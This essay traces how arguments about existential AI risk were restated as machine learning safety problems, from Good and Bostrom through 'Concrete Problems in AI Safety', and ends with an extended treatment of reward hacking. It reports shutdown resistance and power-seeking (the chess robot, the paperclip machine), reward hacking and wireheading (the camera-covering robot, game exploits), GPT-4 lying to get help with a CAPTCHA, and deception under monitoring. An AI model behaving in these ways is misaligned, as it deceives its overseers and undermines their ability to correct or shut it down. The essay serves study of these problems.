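# Restating AI Risk as Machine Learning Problems: How the Case Was Reworded for Academia, and What It Gained and Lost

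## The original argument about AI risk and why many machine learning researchers dismissed it

The original argument about AI risk is that a machine far more capable than people and pursuing the wrong goal could permanently disempower or kill humanity. Writers on the subject call this an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of humanity permanently losing control over its future. Mathematicians, philosophers and independent writers developed the argument between the 1950s and 2014, mostly outside the departments where people built AI systems.

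From about 2014, some of the people persuaded by the original argument about AI risk began restating parts of it as problems in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs improve from data instead of following hand-written rules. They also replaced names such as "Friendly AI" with "alignment" and "AI safety". Until then, many machine learning researchers had regarded the whole subject as science fiction. To judge what the restatement kept and dropped, readers need to know the original argument and why those researchers rejected it.

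### The argument, from Good to Bostrom

Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and at some stage take control (Muehlhauser, 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and said that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" (quoted in Burden et al., 2023, *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*). People often drop that proviso, and organism.earth's collection of quotations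 from Good omits it. The collection does include his view that human survival depends on building the machine early, and his forecast that it would more probably than not arrive in the twentieth century.

Good's reasoning leaves open what the machine would do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, expected the first self-improving AI to have, at least potentially, nearly absolute physical power, and concluded that everything depended on its goals. He called the solution Friendly AI, meaning a system whose actions are, on the whole, benevolent and good for humanity. He later proposed Coherent Extrapolated Volition, in which the machine would act on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, wherever their wishes agreed. Burden et al. point out that he left open how much agreement would be enough. The institute at first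 hoped to build such a system, but later focused on the dangers instead and renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a machine with a harmless goal would still do harm. His *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a conference talk from March 2008, used the example of a robot that always takes the action it predicts will lead to the most chess. Even with no fear of death, this robot would try to prevent anyone from switching it off, because it can't play chess while it is off. By the same reasoning, it would copy itself to other machines and take resources.

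Omohundro took the general form of the argument from economics. A utility function gives each outcome a number for how desirable it is. According to the expected utility theorem, an agent that does not behave as if it were maximising the average value of some such function can be exploited. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, wasting time and fuel. Omohundro argued that a machine able to rewrite itself would have reason to remove such faults, and then to protect its utility function from change. Omohundro called these tendencies "drives" and said they would appear "unless explicitly counteracted". The talk also covers a chess program whose goal is to maximise its internal count of wins. That program can increase the count without playing chess, a fault close to what machine learning researchers would later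 study as reward hacking.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, gave the argument its most careful statement. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) set out two theses. The first, the orthogonality thesis, holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. "Intelligence" here means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. The thesis covers only which combinations are possible, not which goals are likely. It is also compatible with the existence of objective moral facts, since a machine could plan superbly while lacking the ability to grasp them.

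The second, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that some means raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals and in a wide range of situations, so that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Bostrom discussed five: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming smarter, better technology, and resources. Bostrom disliked Omohundro's word "drive". Nobody has a drive to file a tax return, yet filing one serves people with very different aims. There were limits, too. Unlimited acquisition of resources follows most clearly for an agent with no serious rivals, and Bostrom conceded that competition complicates matters in ways nobody fully understood. (Formal versions of the thesis came years later, as theorems.)

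Bostrom's best-known illustration is a machine whose task is to make as many paperclips as possible. It converts the Earth and everyone on it into a paperclip factory, and it stops its overseers from interfering, because interference would mean fewer paperclips. Capping the target helps less than one would expect, because an agent whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips could keep checking that it had made 32, each to specification. Every check slightly raises the probability of success, so if checking doesn't require giving up anything it values, the agent never has a reason to stop. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gathered this material for a general audience and won praise from Bill Gates and Elon Musk.

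Put together, the original argument runs like this:

1. People may build a machine at least as good as they are at designing AI.
2. That machine or its successors may improve far beyond human ability, perhaps quickly.
3. Great ability does not bring a good goal with it, and the goals people know how to write down are poor stand-ins for what they want.
4. For almost any goal, the machine does better by staying in operation, keeping that goal, gathering resources and preventing interference.
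5. People therefore lose control of it and cannot get control back.

The list does not mention malice. In a statement of its aims, the Singularity Institute dismissed the "robot rebellion" as science fiction and said the danger lay in the scarce resources that humans need to survive. The list also contains no measurements and does not refer to any program that existed.

### What machine learning researchers were building

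A machine learning system contains many adjustable numbers. In the most common kind of training, engineers run the system on examples with known answers, such as labeled photographs, and compute its error with a formula called the loss. They then adjust the numbers slightly to reduce the loss, and repeat this many times. Around 2012, faster hardware made this method work very well for neural networks with many layers, starting with image recognition. An image recognition network takes in a picture and outputs a label such as "cat", and it is hard to find anything in it that resembles a plan.

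Reinforcement learning is closer to what Omohundro and Bostrom had in mind. The program, called an agent, receives no correct answers. It acts, and a reward function, a formula that the designers choose, scores its behaviour. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses an action in each state, so that it collects more reward. Researchers usually describe the setting as a Markov decision process, which has these parts:

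- a set of states, the situations the agent can be in;
- a set of actions;
- transition probabilities, which give the chance of reaching each next state from the present state and action;
- a reward for each state and action;
- a discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. If the agent receives rewards r₀, r₁, r₂, …, its total score is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected score.

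Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner earns 1 point per gram of dirt. It can pick up one gram now, or cross the room and pick up five grams ten moves later. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the distant pile is worth 5 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 1.7 points, so the best policy is to cross the room. With γ = 0.8, the pile is worth about 0.5 points, so the best policy is to pick up the nearby gram. The designer has to choose both the reward and γ, and both affect what the trained robot does.

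A reward function resembles Omohundro's utility function but has a different role. Omohundro's machine contains its utility function and uses it to plan. A reward function is used to train a policy, and the finished policy may contain no copy of it. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) still treated it as an open question whether policies trained without an explicit planning component come to plan towards goals of their own. Burden et al. add that people, the most generally intelligent species known, do not obviously maximise any utility function. The original argument assumed a planner like Omohundro's, and in 2014 nobody could show that machine learning would produce one.

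### Why many researchers dismissed it

The field's leading professional society, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), examined the matter in 2008 and 2009. It convened a panel of 25 researchers, including Tom Dietterich, Tom Mitchell and Andrew Ng, according to AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures*. *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, by co-chairs Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman (2009), reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and large-scale loss of control. The panel suggested outreach to explain how unlikely such outcomes were. Some panelists still wanted research to define "intelligence explosion" properly, and the panel broadly agreed that methods for verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable, an interest that didn't require believing in superintelligence. In later slides titled *Intelligence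 Explosion*, Selman recalled that the warnings had come from outside AI and had struck the panel as alarmist.

Michael I. Jordan of Berkeley, one of the most respected figures in machine learning, was asked about believers in the singularity, a popular name for the moment when machine progress runs away from people, in Lee Gomes's interview *Machine-Learning Maestro Michael Jordan on the Delusions of Big Data* (2014). He answered that the subject was part philosophy and part literature, and that its proponents "don't produce algorithmic ideas as far as I can tell". For Jordan, research meant finding "a smaller problem that is not about everything". One of his examples was getting a computer to name the second-biggest city in California that is not near a river, which Google's search engine was then unlikely to manage. Language models now answer such questions routinely, but the example suggests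 how far the field then was from a machine that could outwit humanity. The blog post *Thoughts regarding Michael Jordan* (2014) notes that Jordan was displeased with the interview. The blogger thought the topic deserved sound argument, but reported meeting many AI researchers who considered singularity believers crackpots.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and founder of several robot companies, based his argument on the machines that existed at the time. In *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), he wrote that the Roomba vacuum cleaner, perhaps the robot with the most volition in the world, cannot tell a person from any other obstacle. Deep learning could sort images, he wrote, but it gave machines no intent or overarching goals. He thought that with spectacular luck there might be AI with "the intentionality of a lizard" within 30 years. His account described the products of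 2014 accurately but has done badly as a forecast. Ngo and colleagues cite an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that reasoned it should not reveal that it was a robot, then told a person it had a visual impairment to get help with a CAPTCHA.

Brooks's essay was also about "malevolent" AI, whereas the original argument doesn't require malevolence. MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) complained that each camp was stereotyping the other, with mad scientists on one side and naive technophobes on the other. The psychologist Steven Pinker made the charge of anthropomorphism in 2015, writing that AI dystopias project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence (quoted in Scientific American). In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), Yann LeCun similarly argued that AI has no survival instinct because it did not evolve. Neither point addresses the chess robot, which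 resists being switched off because it has to be on to play chess. Still, the proponents had invited the misreading, as when Omohundro told the 2008 audience that the robot would behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

Michael Littman, a reinforcement learning researcher at Brown University, engaged with the steps of the argument. In *'Rise of the Machines' is Not a Likely Future* (2015), he called the destruction of humanity by superintelligent machines "purely science fiction" and said the error lay in the idea of an intelligence explosion. He argued that faster chips cost exponentially more to make and run into physical limits, and that most problems associated with human intelligence are NP-complete, meaning that nobody knows a fast, exact way to solve them. He included factoring numbers among the NP-complete problems, though computer scientists don't generally believe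 it is one. The hardware point has some force against a takeoff within days. The complexity point is much weaker, because Littman also explains that people get by with rough mental models of the world, and nothing in complexity theory stops a machine from having better ones. Good's argument also didn't depend on ever-faster chips, and the Singularity Institute had said that it expected AI to be a software problem.

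Other researchers thought the question was merely premature. In an interview reported in Jezebel's *The case against killer robots*, Ng compared working on evil AI to working on overpopulation on Mars. His choice of what to work on was defensible, but the field did not agree on the timing it assumed. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) summarises a survey in which the most-cited living AI scientists strongly expected machines to be able to do most human jobs at some point this century, but thought the date very hard to predict.

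### What academic legitimacy consists of

Jordan's remark about algorithmic ideas is more about what a field rewards than whether the argument is true. In machine learning, an idea becomes legitimate when people can build careers on it. Specialists review papers before a conference or journal accepts them. Researchers use benchmarks, which are shared tasks with numerical scores, to compare methods with rival groups and show progress to outsiders. Doctoral students need questions they can answer in a few years and defend in a thesis. Universities and laboratories then hire people who have published such papers, and citations show that other researchers found the work useful.

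By 2014 the original argument had some of this, but outside mainstream machine learning. Bostrom held an Oxford post in philosophy and published in *Minds and Machines* after comments from three anonymous referees. Omohundro's paper appeared in the proceedings of a small conference on artificial general intelligence. Yudkowsky wrote mostly for the institute and for LessWrong, an online forum. Alexander Kruel, who began emailing professors in 2011 for the forum's *Interview series on risks from AI*, told them in a standard message that this was "an informal interview for a community blog" by someone who was not a journalist and had no formal academic ties. A machine learning student who found the argument convincing had no dataset to download and no score to beat. As late as 2022 Ngo and colleagues judged that most writing on the danger used abstract concepts, many from older kinds of AI,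 without grounding them in modern methods.

By then, opinion in the field had begun to shift for reasons that had little to do with philosophy. About five years after the AAAI panel, Selman saw sentiment change among a good fraction of AI researchers and attributed it mainly to machine perception finally starting to work.

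## The case for stating AI risk as machine learning problems

As opinion in the field shifted, several people wrote documents to give machine learning researchers safety problems to work on. They restated parts of the original argument about AI risk, sometimes under new names, so that academics would take them up.

### The argument for recasting

No single source seems to give the whole argument for restating AI risk as machine learning problems. Its premises are scattered through the letters, papers and interviews of the period, and each premise faces a serious objection.

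1. Researchers take up problems that they can test. Michael Jordan had complained that believers in the singularity produced no algorithmic ideas, and a problem that comes with an experiment answers him. But the problems that are easiest to test may not be the ones that matter most, and the original argument concerns machines that nobody could yet build.
2. Present systems show small versions of the feared failures. A program that cheats at a video game and a superintelligence that takes the world's resources are both maximising a badly chosen score. The catastrophe, however, depends on something the game program lacks, which is the ability to foresee that people will intervene and to stop them.
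3. Methods that fix the small versions will carry over to far more capable systems. Taylor and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, gave the reason for doubt: a fix may work only because the system doesn't know some fact or can't think of some strategy, and then it stops working when the system improves.
4. Academic acceptance brings talented people. But people who come for the technical problem may not share the concern behind it, and they may take the field somewhere else.
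5. Leaving out extreme scenarios costs little, because the technical problem is the same without them. Yet the scenarios tell researchers how good a solution has to be. A company could sell a robot that breaks a vase once in a thousand jobs, whereas nobody should accept a one in a thousand chance of losing control for good.

Leaving out the scenarios also makes researchers less likely to develop methods that would work in them. A researcher who has never thought about a machine that outwits its overseers has no reason to check whether a fix would work on one. Taylor and colleagues wanted guarantees that they admitted would look extreme in ordinary machine learning, such as a guarantee that a system makes no significant mistakes after a certain period. Someone trying to improve a photo app would consider that standard unreasonable.

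Supporters of restating AI risk as machine learning problems also argued that the work would make existing products more reliable even if none of it carried over to future, more advanced systems. That is a good defence of the research, but it gives no reason to expect the research to reduce existential risk.

### The open letter of 2015

From 2 to 4 January 2015, the Future of Life Institute, a volunteer-run non-profit that works to reduce existential risks, held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI. A week later it announced an open letter, as Galef (2015) reported in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*. The letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Future of Life Institute, 2015), is short and mild. Its central demand is that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". It refers to "potential pitfalls" but contains nothing about extinction,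 superintelligence or loss of control.

The letter called for safety research in terms that almost anyone could accept, and people with very different views signed it. They included Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, three leaders of the neural network revival, and Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman, who had chaired the sceptical AAAI panel. Nick Bostrom, Steve Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky signed too. LeCun later wrote that AI has no survival instinct, so his signature can hardly count as agreement with the original argument. Still, at the time of the panel, it would have been hard to imagine respected researchers joining Yudkowsky in a call for safety research. Nearly 7,000 people had signed by the time *AI Magazine* (2015) printed the letter, and the total later passed 11,000.

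Within days, on 15 January, Elon Musk announced a $10 million donation for research grants to carry out the letter's proposals, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots. The donation is weaker evidence for the benefits of academic acceptance than it looks, because Musk had already praised Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and didn't need a mild letter to persuade him.

The letter came with a longer list of research topics by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in a paper with the same title. Stuart Russell was a co-author of the standard AI textbook, Daniel Dewey worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, and Max Tegmark was a physicist and president of the Future of Life Institute. They sorted short-term work on reliable systems under four headings:

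- verification: "Did I build the system right?"
- validity: "Did I build the right system?"
- security: how to stop outsiders from manipulating the system;
- control: "OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?"

A proof about a system shows that if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the system's behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. This form makes the difference between verification and validity clear, because the proof can be correct and the system can still do harm if φ is false in the real world or ψ is not what people wanted. Russell and colleagues used the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that has to clean up as much dirt as possible. It can meet this requirement perfectly by emptying its container onto the floor and cleaning up the same dirt again, forever. No proof can rule out this kind of mistake in general, because nobody has a formal definition of "desirable" to check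 ψ against.

"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" used the same four headings for long-term work as for short-term work, and its long-term section restated nearly all of the original argument. Under validity, it discussed the difficulty of writing down human values and the danger that a very capable agent would seize control of its own reward signal. Under security, it discussed "containers" for systems that might be dangerous outside them. Under control, it explained why a machine with a task would avoid being switched off, and called for work on corrigibility, an agent's disposition to let people correct it or shut it down. It also listed resource acquisition and the intelligence explosion, and quoted both the AAAI panel's scepticism about the explosion and its request for more research.

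The shared headings let a reader go from vacuum cleaners to superintelligence without learning a new vocabulary. Russell and colleagues argued that even a small chance of superintelligence justifies modest spending, just as a small chance of fire justifies home insurance. They also argued that experts are poor at ruling things out. Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. Some people still called the agenda "anti-AI", and Russell and colleagues felt they had to deny it.

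### Steinhardt's two questions

Jacob Steinhardt signed the letter as a doctoral student at Stanford. Later that year he wrote *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems* (2015) for his own field. It asks whether AI deserves as much care as engineers give a bridge, and then whether it deserves more.

The comparison with bridges didn't depend on superintelligence. Steinhardt wrote that trained models are opaque and that engineers can't divide them into parts to check separately. Models also fail when the data change. One program for picking out names in text scored 92% on one dataset but 58% on another that looked very similar. He expected few machine learning researchers to dispute this, but he thought far too few were working on these problems.

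He tentatively agreed that extra precautions were warranted, counting only dangers that could affect a large fraction of the world's population. His list included cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, sudden mass unemployment and "mis-optimization". The last of these is the original argument for AI risk, in which a highly capable AI acquires a great deal of power, pursues too narrow a goal and harms humanity as a result.

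What Steinhardt added was a reason that came from machine learning. A system with false beliefs makes wrong predictions, so the world keeps correcting it. A system with bad values may predict everything correctly, and nothing in the world tells it that its values are bad. Researchers should therefore expect ability to improve more easily than values. Collecting better data about values is hard as well, because people are often wrong about what they value and often act against it. (The asymmetry is less complete than it was. Developers now routinely train language models on people's judgments of their answers, which does supply a signal about values, though a model can also learn to please the judges.)

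Steinhardt proposed research topics that a student could start on, such as learning values from behaviour, learning from unreliable evidence, and making a system's reasoning transparent. He rejected the strongest form of Bostrom's orthogonality thesis but thought the difficulty of learning values often led to similar conclusions, so a colleague could share the concern without accepting the philosophical argument. He used the possibility of catastrophe to explain why the topics mattered, so his essay recast the risk without leaving out extreme scenarios.

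### "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

In June 2016 Steinhardt and five co-authors released *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which focused instead on accidents. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané were at Google Brain, John Schulman was at OpenAI, and Paul Christiano was at Berkeley. They defined an accident as unintended, harmful behaviour that results from the poor design of an AI system in real use. They left out privacy, security, fairness and the economic and military effects of AI, although they supported work on several of them.

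*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* sorts accidents by where the design goes wrong. The objective function, the formula that a system learns to maximise, may be wrong. It may be right but impractical to evaluate often. Even if it is right and can be evaluated often, the system may do harm because of how it learns. The paper illustrates all five of its problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

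| Where the fault lies | Problem | What the robot might do |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong objective | Side effects | Knock over a vase because that makes cleaning faster |
| Wrong objective | Reward hacking | Disable its own vision so that it finds no mess |
| Costly objective | Scalable supervision | Throw away someone's phone, because it can't keep asking people what is theirs |
| Bad learning process | Safe exploration | Try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet |
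| Bad learning process | Distributional shift | Use habits from the office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous |

Public discussion had focused on superintelligent agents with badly chosen objectives. Amodei and colleagues argued that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios to productively discuss accidents", and that doing so could make the discussion speculative and imprecise. They expected the problems that cause accidents to matter more as systems became more capable, worked in more complex environments and acted with less human oversight, and they did not claim that the extreme scenarios were wrong.

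The word "accident" made this possible because it covers harm of any size, from a broken vase to the end of humanity, so a reader who worried about only one of them could accept the definition. Some of Bostrom's reasoning survived in the discussion of side effects, where Amodei and colleagues warned that an agent might cause major disruption for "even a tiny advantage" in its task, much as the paperclip machine would. But the claim that a capable machine would resist being switched off has no heading of its own, and the side-effects section deals with shutdown in a parenthesis, as "an interesting problem in its own right".

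Amodei explained the choice two months later in an interview that Conn (2016) published as *Transcript*. He had read Bostrom and Yudkowsky, found them thought-provoking, and did not rule out the extreme scenarios. He differed with them on "tactical" grounds. He wanted an "empirical feedback loop", in which a researcher guesses how a system might fail, tests the guess, finds it partly right and tries again. He said that if a system more powerful than people had the paper's five problems, some of the scenarios Bostrom describes would result. He could only hope that solving the problems in weak systems would help with strong ones.

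Olah and Christiano, who co-wrote the paper, presented it to the public in similar terms. In *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (2016), Olah called most earlier discussion "very hypothetical and speculative" and described the five problems as minor for the moment but important for future systems. In OpenAI's *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016), Christiano and Greg Brockman wrote that many machine learning researchers had wondered how much safety research was possible yet.

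Amodei said the paper was received better than he had expected. Oren Etzioni, a prominent critic of long-term worries about AI, told a reporter that these were "the right people asking the right questions". Amodei thought such critics had mostly objected to vagueness, and that they liked a problem on which someone could "sit down and write a paper". People new to the field and people already in it had told him they wanted to work on the topics. The paper also pleased people who had long-term worries. In *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain*, Krakovna (2016) welcomed it on behalf of the Future of Life Institute as relevant to both near-term and long-term safety. All this is early testimony from interested parties, but it supports the premise that researchers take up what they can test. Nothing suggests, however, that Etzioni changed his mind about superintelligence when he praised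 the questions.

Other critics thought that superintelligence drew attention away from harm that was already happening. Kate Crawford of Microsoft, quoted by Baum (2016) in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, called it "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". Restating the risk as machine learning problems partly met this objection, because the five problems did occur in existing products. Amodei explained distributional shift to Baum using the example of Google's photo software, which had labelled people of colour as gorillas after training on too few pictures of them. The same term also covered a future machine's failure in unfamiliar surroundings.

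### "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety"

Five years later Steinhardt and Schulman revised the list with Dan Hendrycks of Berkeley and Nicholas Carlini of Google. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, replaced the five problems with four broader ones:

- robustness, or withstanding attackers and rare, extreme events;
- monitoring, or detecting misuse, unexpected abilities and hidden behaviour;
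- alignment, or building systems that represent human values and pursue them safely;
- systemic safety, or using machine learning to protect the setting in which people run AI, for example through better computer security.

Distributional shift moved under robustness, and side effects and reward hacking moved under alignment. Safe exploration and scalable supervision were no longer listed separately. The new headings also covered deliberate misuse of AI, so the list was no longer limited to accidents. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues warned that models trained for hacking could make cyberattacks much easier, though they called the severity of that risk speculative. AI developers have since reported cyberattacks in which people misused their models.

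Monitoring was the largest addition, prompted by large language models that had begun to show abilities nobody had trained them to have, such as GPT-3's arithmetic. Hendrycks and colleagues reasoned that a future agent might also learn to deceive, without any malice, if deception won it more human approval. They pointed to simulated organisms that evolved to "play dead" when they detected a monitor and behaved differently afterwards. In the alignment section, they listed self-preservation and power-seeking among the unintended goals that researchers should try to detect. As systems became more capable, the research list moved back towards the original argument. To convey the stakes, though, Hendrycks and colleagues still used familiar disasters, such as Chernobyl and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people.

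Hendrycks and colleagues also had a better answer to the worry that today's methods might not carry over to stronger systems. Amodei and colleagues had said only that they expected their problems to grow in importance. Hendrycks and colleagues made this a test for inclusion, concentrating on cases where greater ability should make a system less safe or where the problem looked likely to get harder within the decade. The test helps identify problems that will still exist in stronger systems, but it can't show that today's solutions will still work on them.

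In their discussion of robustness, Hendrycks and colleagues accepted that simplified problems drive progress but advised against concentrating too heavily on any one of them. Many researchers had studied attacks in which someone alters an image by a strictly limited amount, usually too little for a person to notice, and a classifier then mislabels it. The limit is easy to define and makes methods easy to compare, but real attackers need not respect it. Someone who wants to get malicious software past a detector, for example, can change the program in any way that works.

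By the early 2020s, some technical writers had stopped avoiding the subject of existential risk. Critch and Krueger (2020) put it in their title, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, and recommended I. J. Good, Yudkowsky and Bostrom as further reading. A year after "Unsolved Problems", *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) discussed systems "more powerful than us" in its abstract and offered a guide to analysing existential risk. Restating AI risk as machine learning problems may have prepared the audience for such papers, but rapid progress in AI may equally have done so, and the two effects are hard to separate.

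### A small test of what researchers like to read

In December 2022 Vael Gates and Collin Burns reported a pilot study of how machine learning researchers respond to introductions to AI risk. They chose researchers at random from the 2021 authors at three leading conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, and about 28 took part. Each went through eight texts and talks and rated each one from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how far they agreed with it and how informative they found it.

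Steinhardt's blog posts, titled "More Is Different for AI", came first on all three measures. Next came a talk by Gates on what researchers think about AI, and an essay in which Sam Bowman urged language researchers to engage with safety concerns. Pieces by Schulman and Russell fell in the middle, followed by a talk by Christiano. Ajeya Cotra's "Why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning" was near the bottom, and Joe Carlsmith's talk "Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI" was last. In written comments, participants asked for empirical evidence and for texts by AI researchers. Some disliked philosophical approaches and the emphasis on existential risk.

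The study is very weak evidence for recasting, although its ranking is what a supporter would predict. It had only 28 participants, who all read the texts in the same order, so an early text could have affected reactions to later ones. Gates and Burns had picked mostly short pieces aimed at machine learning researchers. The pieces differed in author, length, format and content as well as tone, so the ratings could reflect a preference for well-known names rather than a dislike of philosophy. Above all, the ratings do not measure whether anyone changed their mind. Steinhardt's posts barely mention alignment and make no explicit claim about existential risk, so readers may have liked them because they contained little to dispute.

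Gates's talk fits the pattern less well, because it dealt with alignment and existential risk throughout and still ranked near the top. However, participants probably knew that the speaker was also running the survey and had not yet paid them.

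## Reward hacking

Reward hacking descends more directly from the original argument about AI risk than the other four problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" do. In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom used the term "perverse instantiation" for a machine that achieves its goal as stated but violates what its programmers meant. A machine whose goal is to make people smile, for example, might paralyse their faces into permanent grins. Bostrom assumed that such a machine could understand that nobody wanted this, but would do it anyway because its goal was to produce smiles, whatever the programmers had meant.

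The original argument also included wireheading. The name comes from experiments in which rats with wires in their brains repeatedly pressed a lever to stimulate themselves. An AI wireheads when it takes control of the signal that measures its success, as Omohundro's chess program does when it raises its own count of wins without playing. Bostrom pointed out that a capable wireheading machine could still be dangerous, because it would have reason to gather resources and keep people away from the signal.

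Amodei and colleagues described reward hacking as a generalization of wireheading. An agent hacks its reward when it scores highly on the reward function in a way that defeats the designer's intent. The definition covers Bostrom's grins and Omohundro's chess program, but an agent can meet it without understanding anything, which is why researchers could study reward hacking in video games. The definition no longer included the idea of a machine that knows what people meant and disregards it.

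### A robot that covers its camera

Suppose an office has ten messes, and a cleaning robot earns 1 point for each mess its camera no longer shows. The robot can clean eight of the messes and lose 3 points for effort, or cover the camera and lose 0.5.

| What the robot does | Messes out of view | Messes cleaned | Reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleans | 8 | 8 | 8 − 3 = 5 | 8 − 3 = 5 |
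| Covers the camera | 10 | 0 | 10 − 0.5 = 9.5 | 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 |

While the robot only cleans, the reward measures its work perfectly. If it covers the camera on a fraction p of its shifts, its average reward is 5 + 4.5p and its average true value is 5 − 5.5p, so every adjustment that raises the reward makes the robot worse at its job. Training keeps raising p until the robot covers the camera on every shift.

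Capping the reward at 5 makes cleaning and covering the camera equally rewarding, so the robot has no reason to prefer cleaning. Bolting down the camera works better. If that reduces the net reward for covering it by 6, to 4, cleaning earns more. This fix stops working if the robot discovers that it can turn off the lights instead.

This robot's software has no bugs, since the reward function computes exactly what the designer wrote. Other reward hacks do exploit bugs. Amodei and colleagues imagined an agent that finds a buffer overflow, a programming error that lets data spill into neighbouring memory, and uses it to set its own score. To the agent, the programmer's mistake is just part of how the environment works.

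Reward hacking also differs from a side effect. A robot that knocks over a vase while cleaning has still cleaned the office, and its reward measures the messes correctly but leaves out the vase. When the robot covers its camera, it is rewarded as if the messes were gone.

Goal misgeneralization is harder to tell apart from reward hacking. Here the reward is correct, but the agent learns a different goal that earned the same reward in training. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, cite an agent rewarded for collecting a coin. In training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so the agent learned to run right. If someone moves the coin, the agent runs past it and its score falls, whereas a reward hacker's score stays high. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for MIRI, draws the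 line differently and counts as a reward hacker a pneumonia-detection program that had learned to recognise which hospital took the X-ray. The program did much worse on unfamiliar scans, so judged by its score, it had misgeneralized.

### Six ways a reward can go wrong

It is tempting to blame each reward hack on a careless designer. Amodei and colleagues argued that hacks have general causes, which made them a subject for research, and they listed six:

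- **Partly observed goals.** The designer wants a clean office, but the robot has only its camera images, so the reward counts the messes it can see. Some formula over observations and actions always matches the true goal, but it is usually far too complicated to use.
- **Complicated systems.** The more code an agent and its surroundings contain, the more flaws there are to exploit. In principle an agent could run arbitrary code from inside the game Super Mario.
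- **Abstract rewards.** Nobody has a formula for "tidy" or "helpful", so designers may train a neural network to recognise it, and some inputs fool the network into giving absurdly high scores.
- **Goodhart's law.** A measure that tracks success under ordinary conditions can stop doing so once someone aims at it. A robot that cleans more normally uses more bleach, but if bleach earns the reward, the robot can pour it down the drain.
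- **Feedback loops.** A program that shows popular advertisements in larger type makes them more popular still, until a brief run of clicks becomes permanent dominance.
- **Rewards computed inside the environment.** Theory treats the reward as something beyond the agent's reach, but in practice a sensor or a chip has to compute it, and an agent that can act widely enough could tamper with that hardware.

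The last cause is wireheading, which Amodei and colleagues thought especially hard to prevent. They were most concerned about cases where a person helps supply the reward, because the agent then has an incentive "to coerce or harm them". That remark is very close to the original argument about AI risk, though it takes up only part of a sentence of the paper.

The list still applies. In 2026 several versions of ChatGPT began mentioning goblins and gremlins for no good reason. As Rogero recounts, OpenAI had trained a reward model to favour a "Nerdy" personality, and the reward model happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned mischievous creatures. The models learned to mention creatures, OpenAI used their answers to train new models, and the habit grew. This was a feedback loop that started from a flawed abstract reward.

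### The early cases and a theorem

Engineers had been collecting odd examples of reward hacking for years. Amodei and colleagues cite an evolutionary program that was meant to design a circuit that could keep time. It produced a radio that picked up the regular signal of a nearby computer. In 2016 an agent that OpenAI trained on a boat-racing game drove in circles collecting power-ups and never finished the race. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind gathered many such cases under the name "specification gaming". Rogero repeats two others from their collection. In one, a simulated body exploited a flaw in the physics to slide along the ground instead of learning to walk. In the other, a simulated claw hovered between a ball and the observer so that it seemed to be holding the ball.

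These cases showed how easily competent designers write rewards that an agent can earn without doing what they intended. They are weak evidence about superintelligence, because none of the agents planned its exploit. The claw had no concept of an observer. It moved more or less at random, and training reinforced the positions that earned approval.

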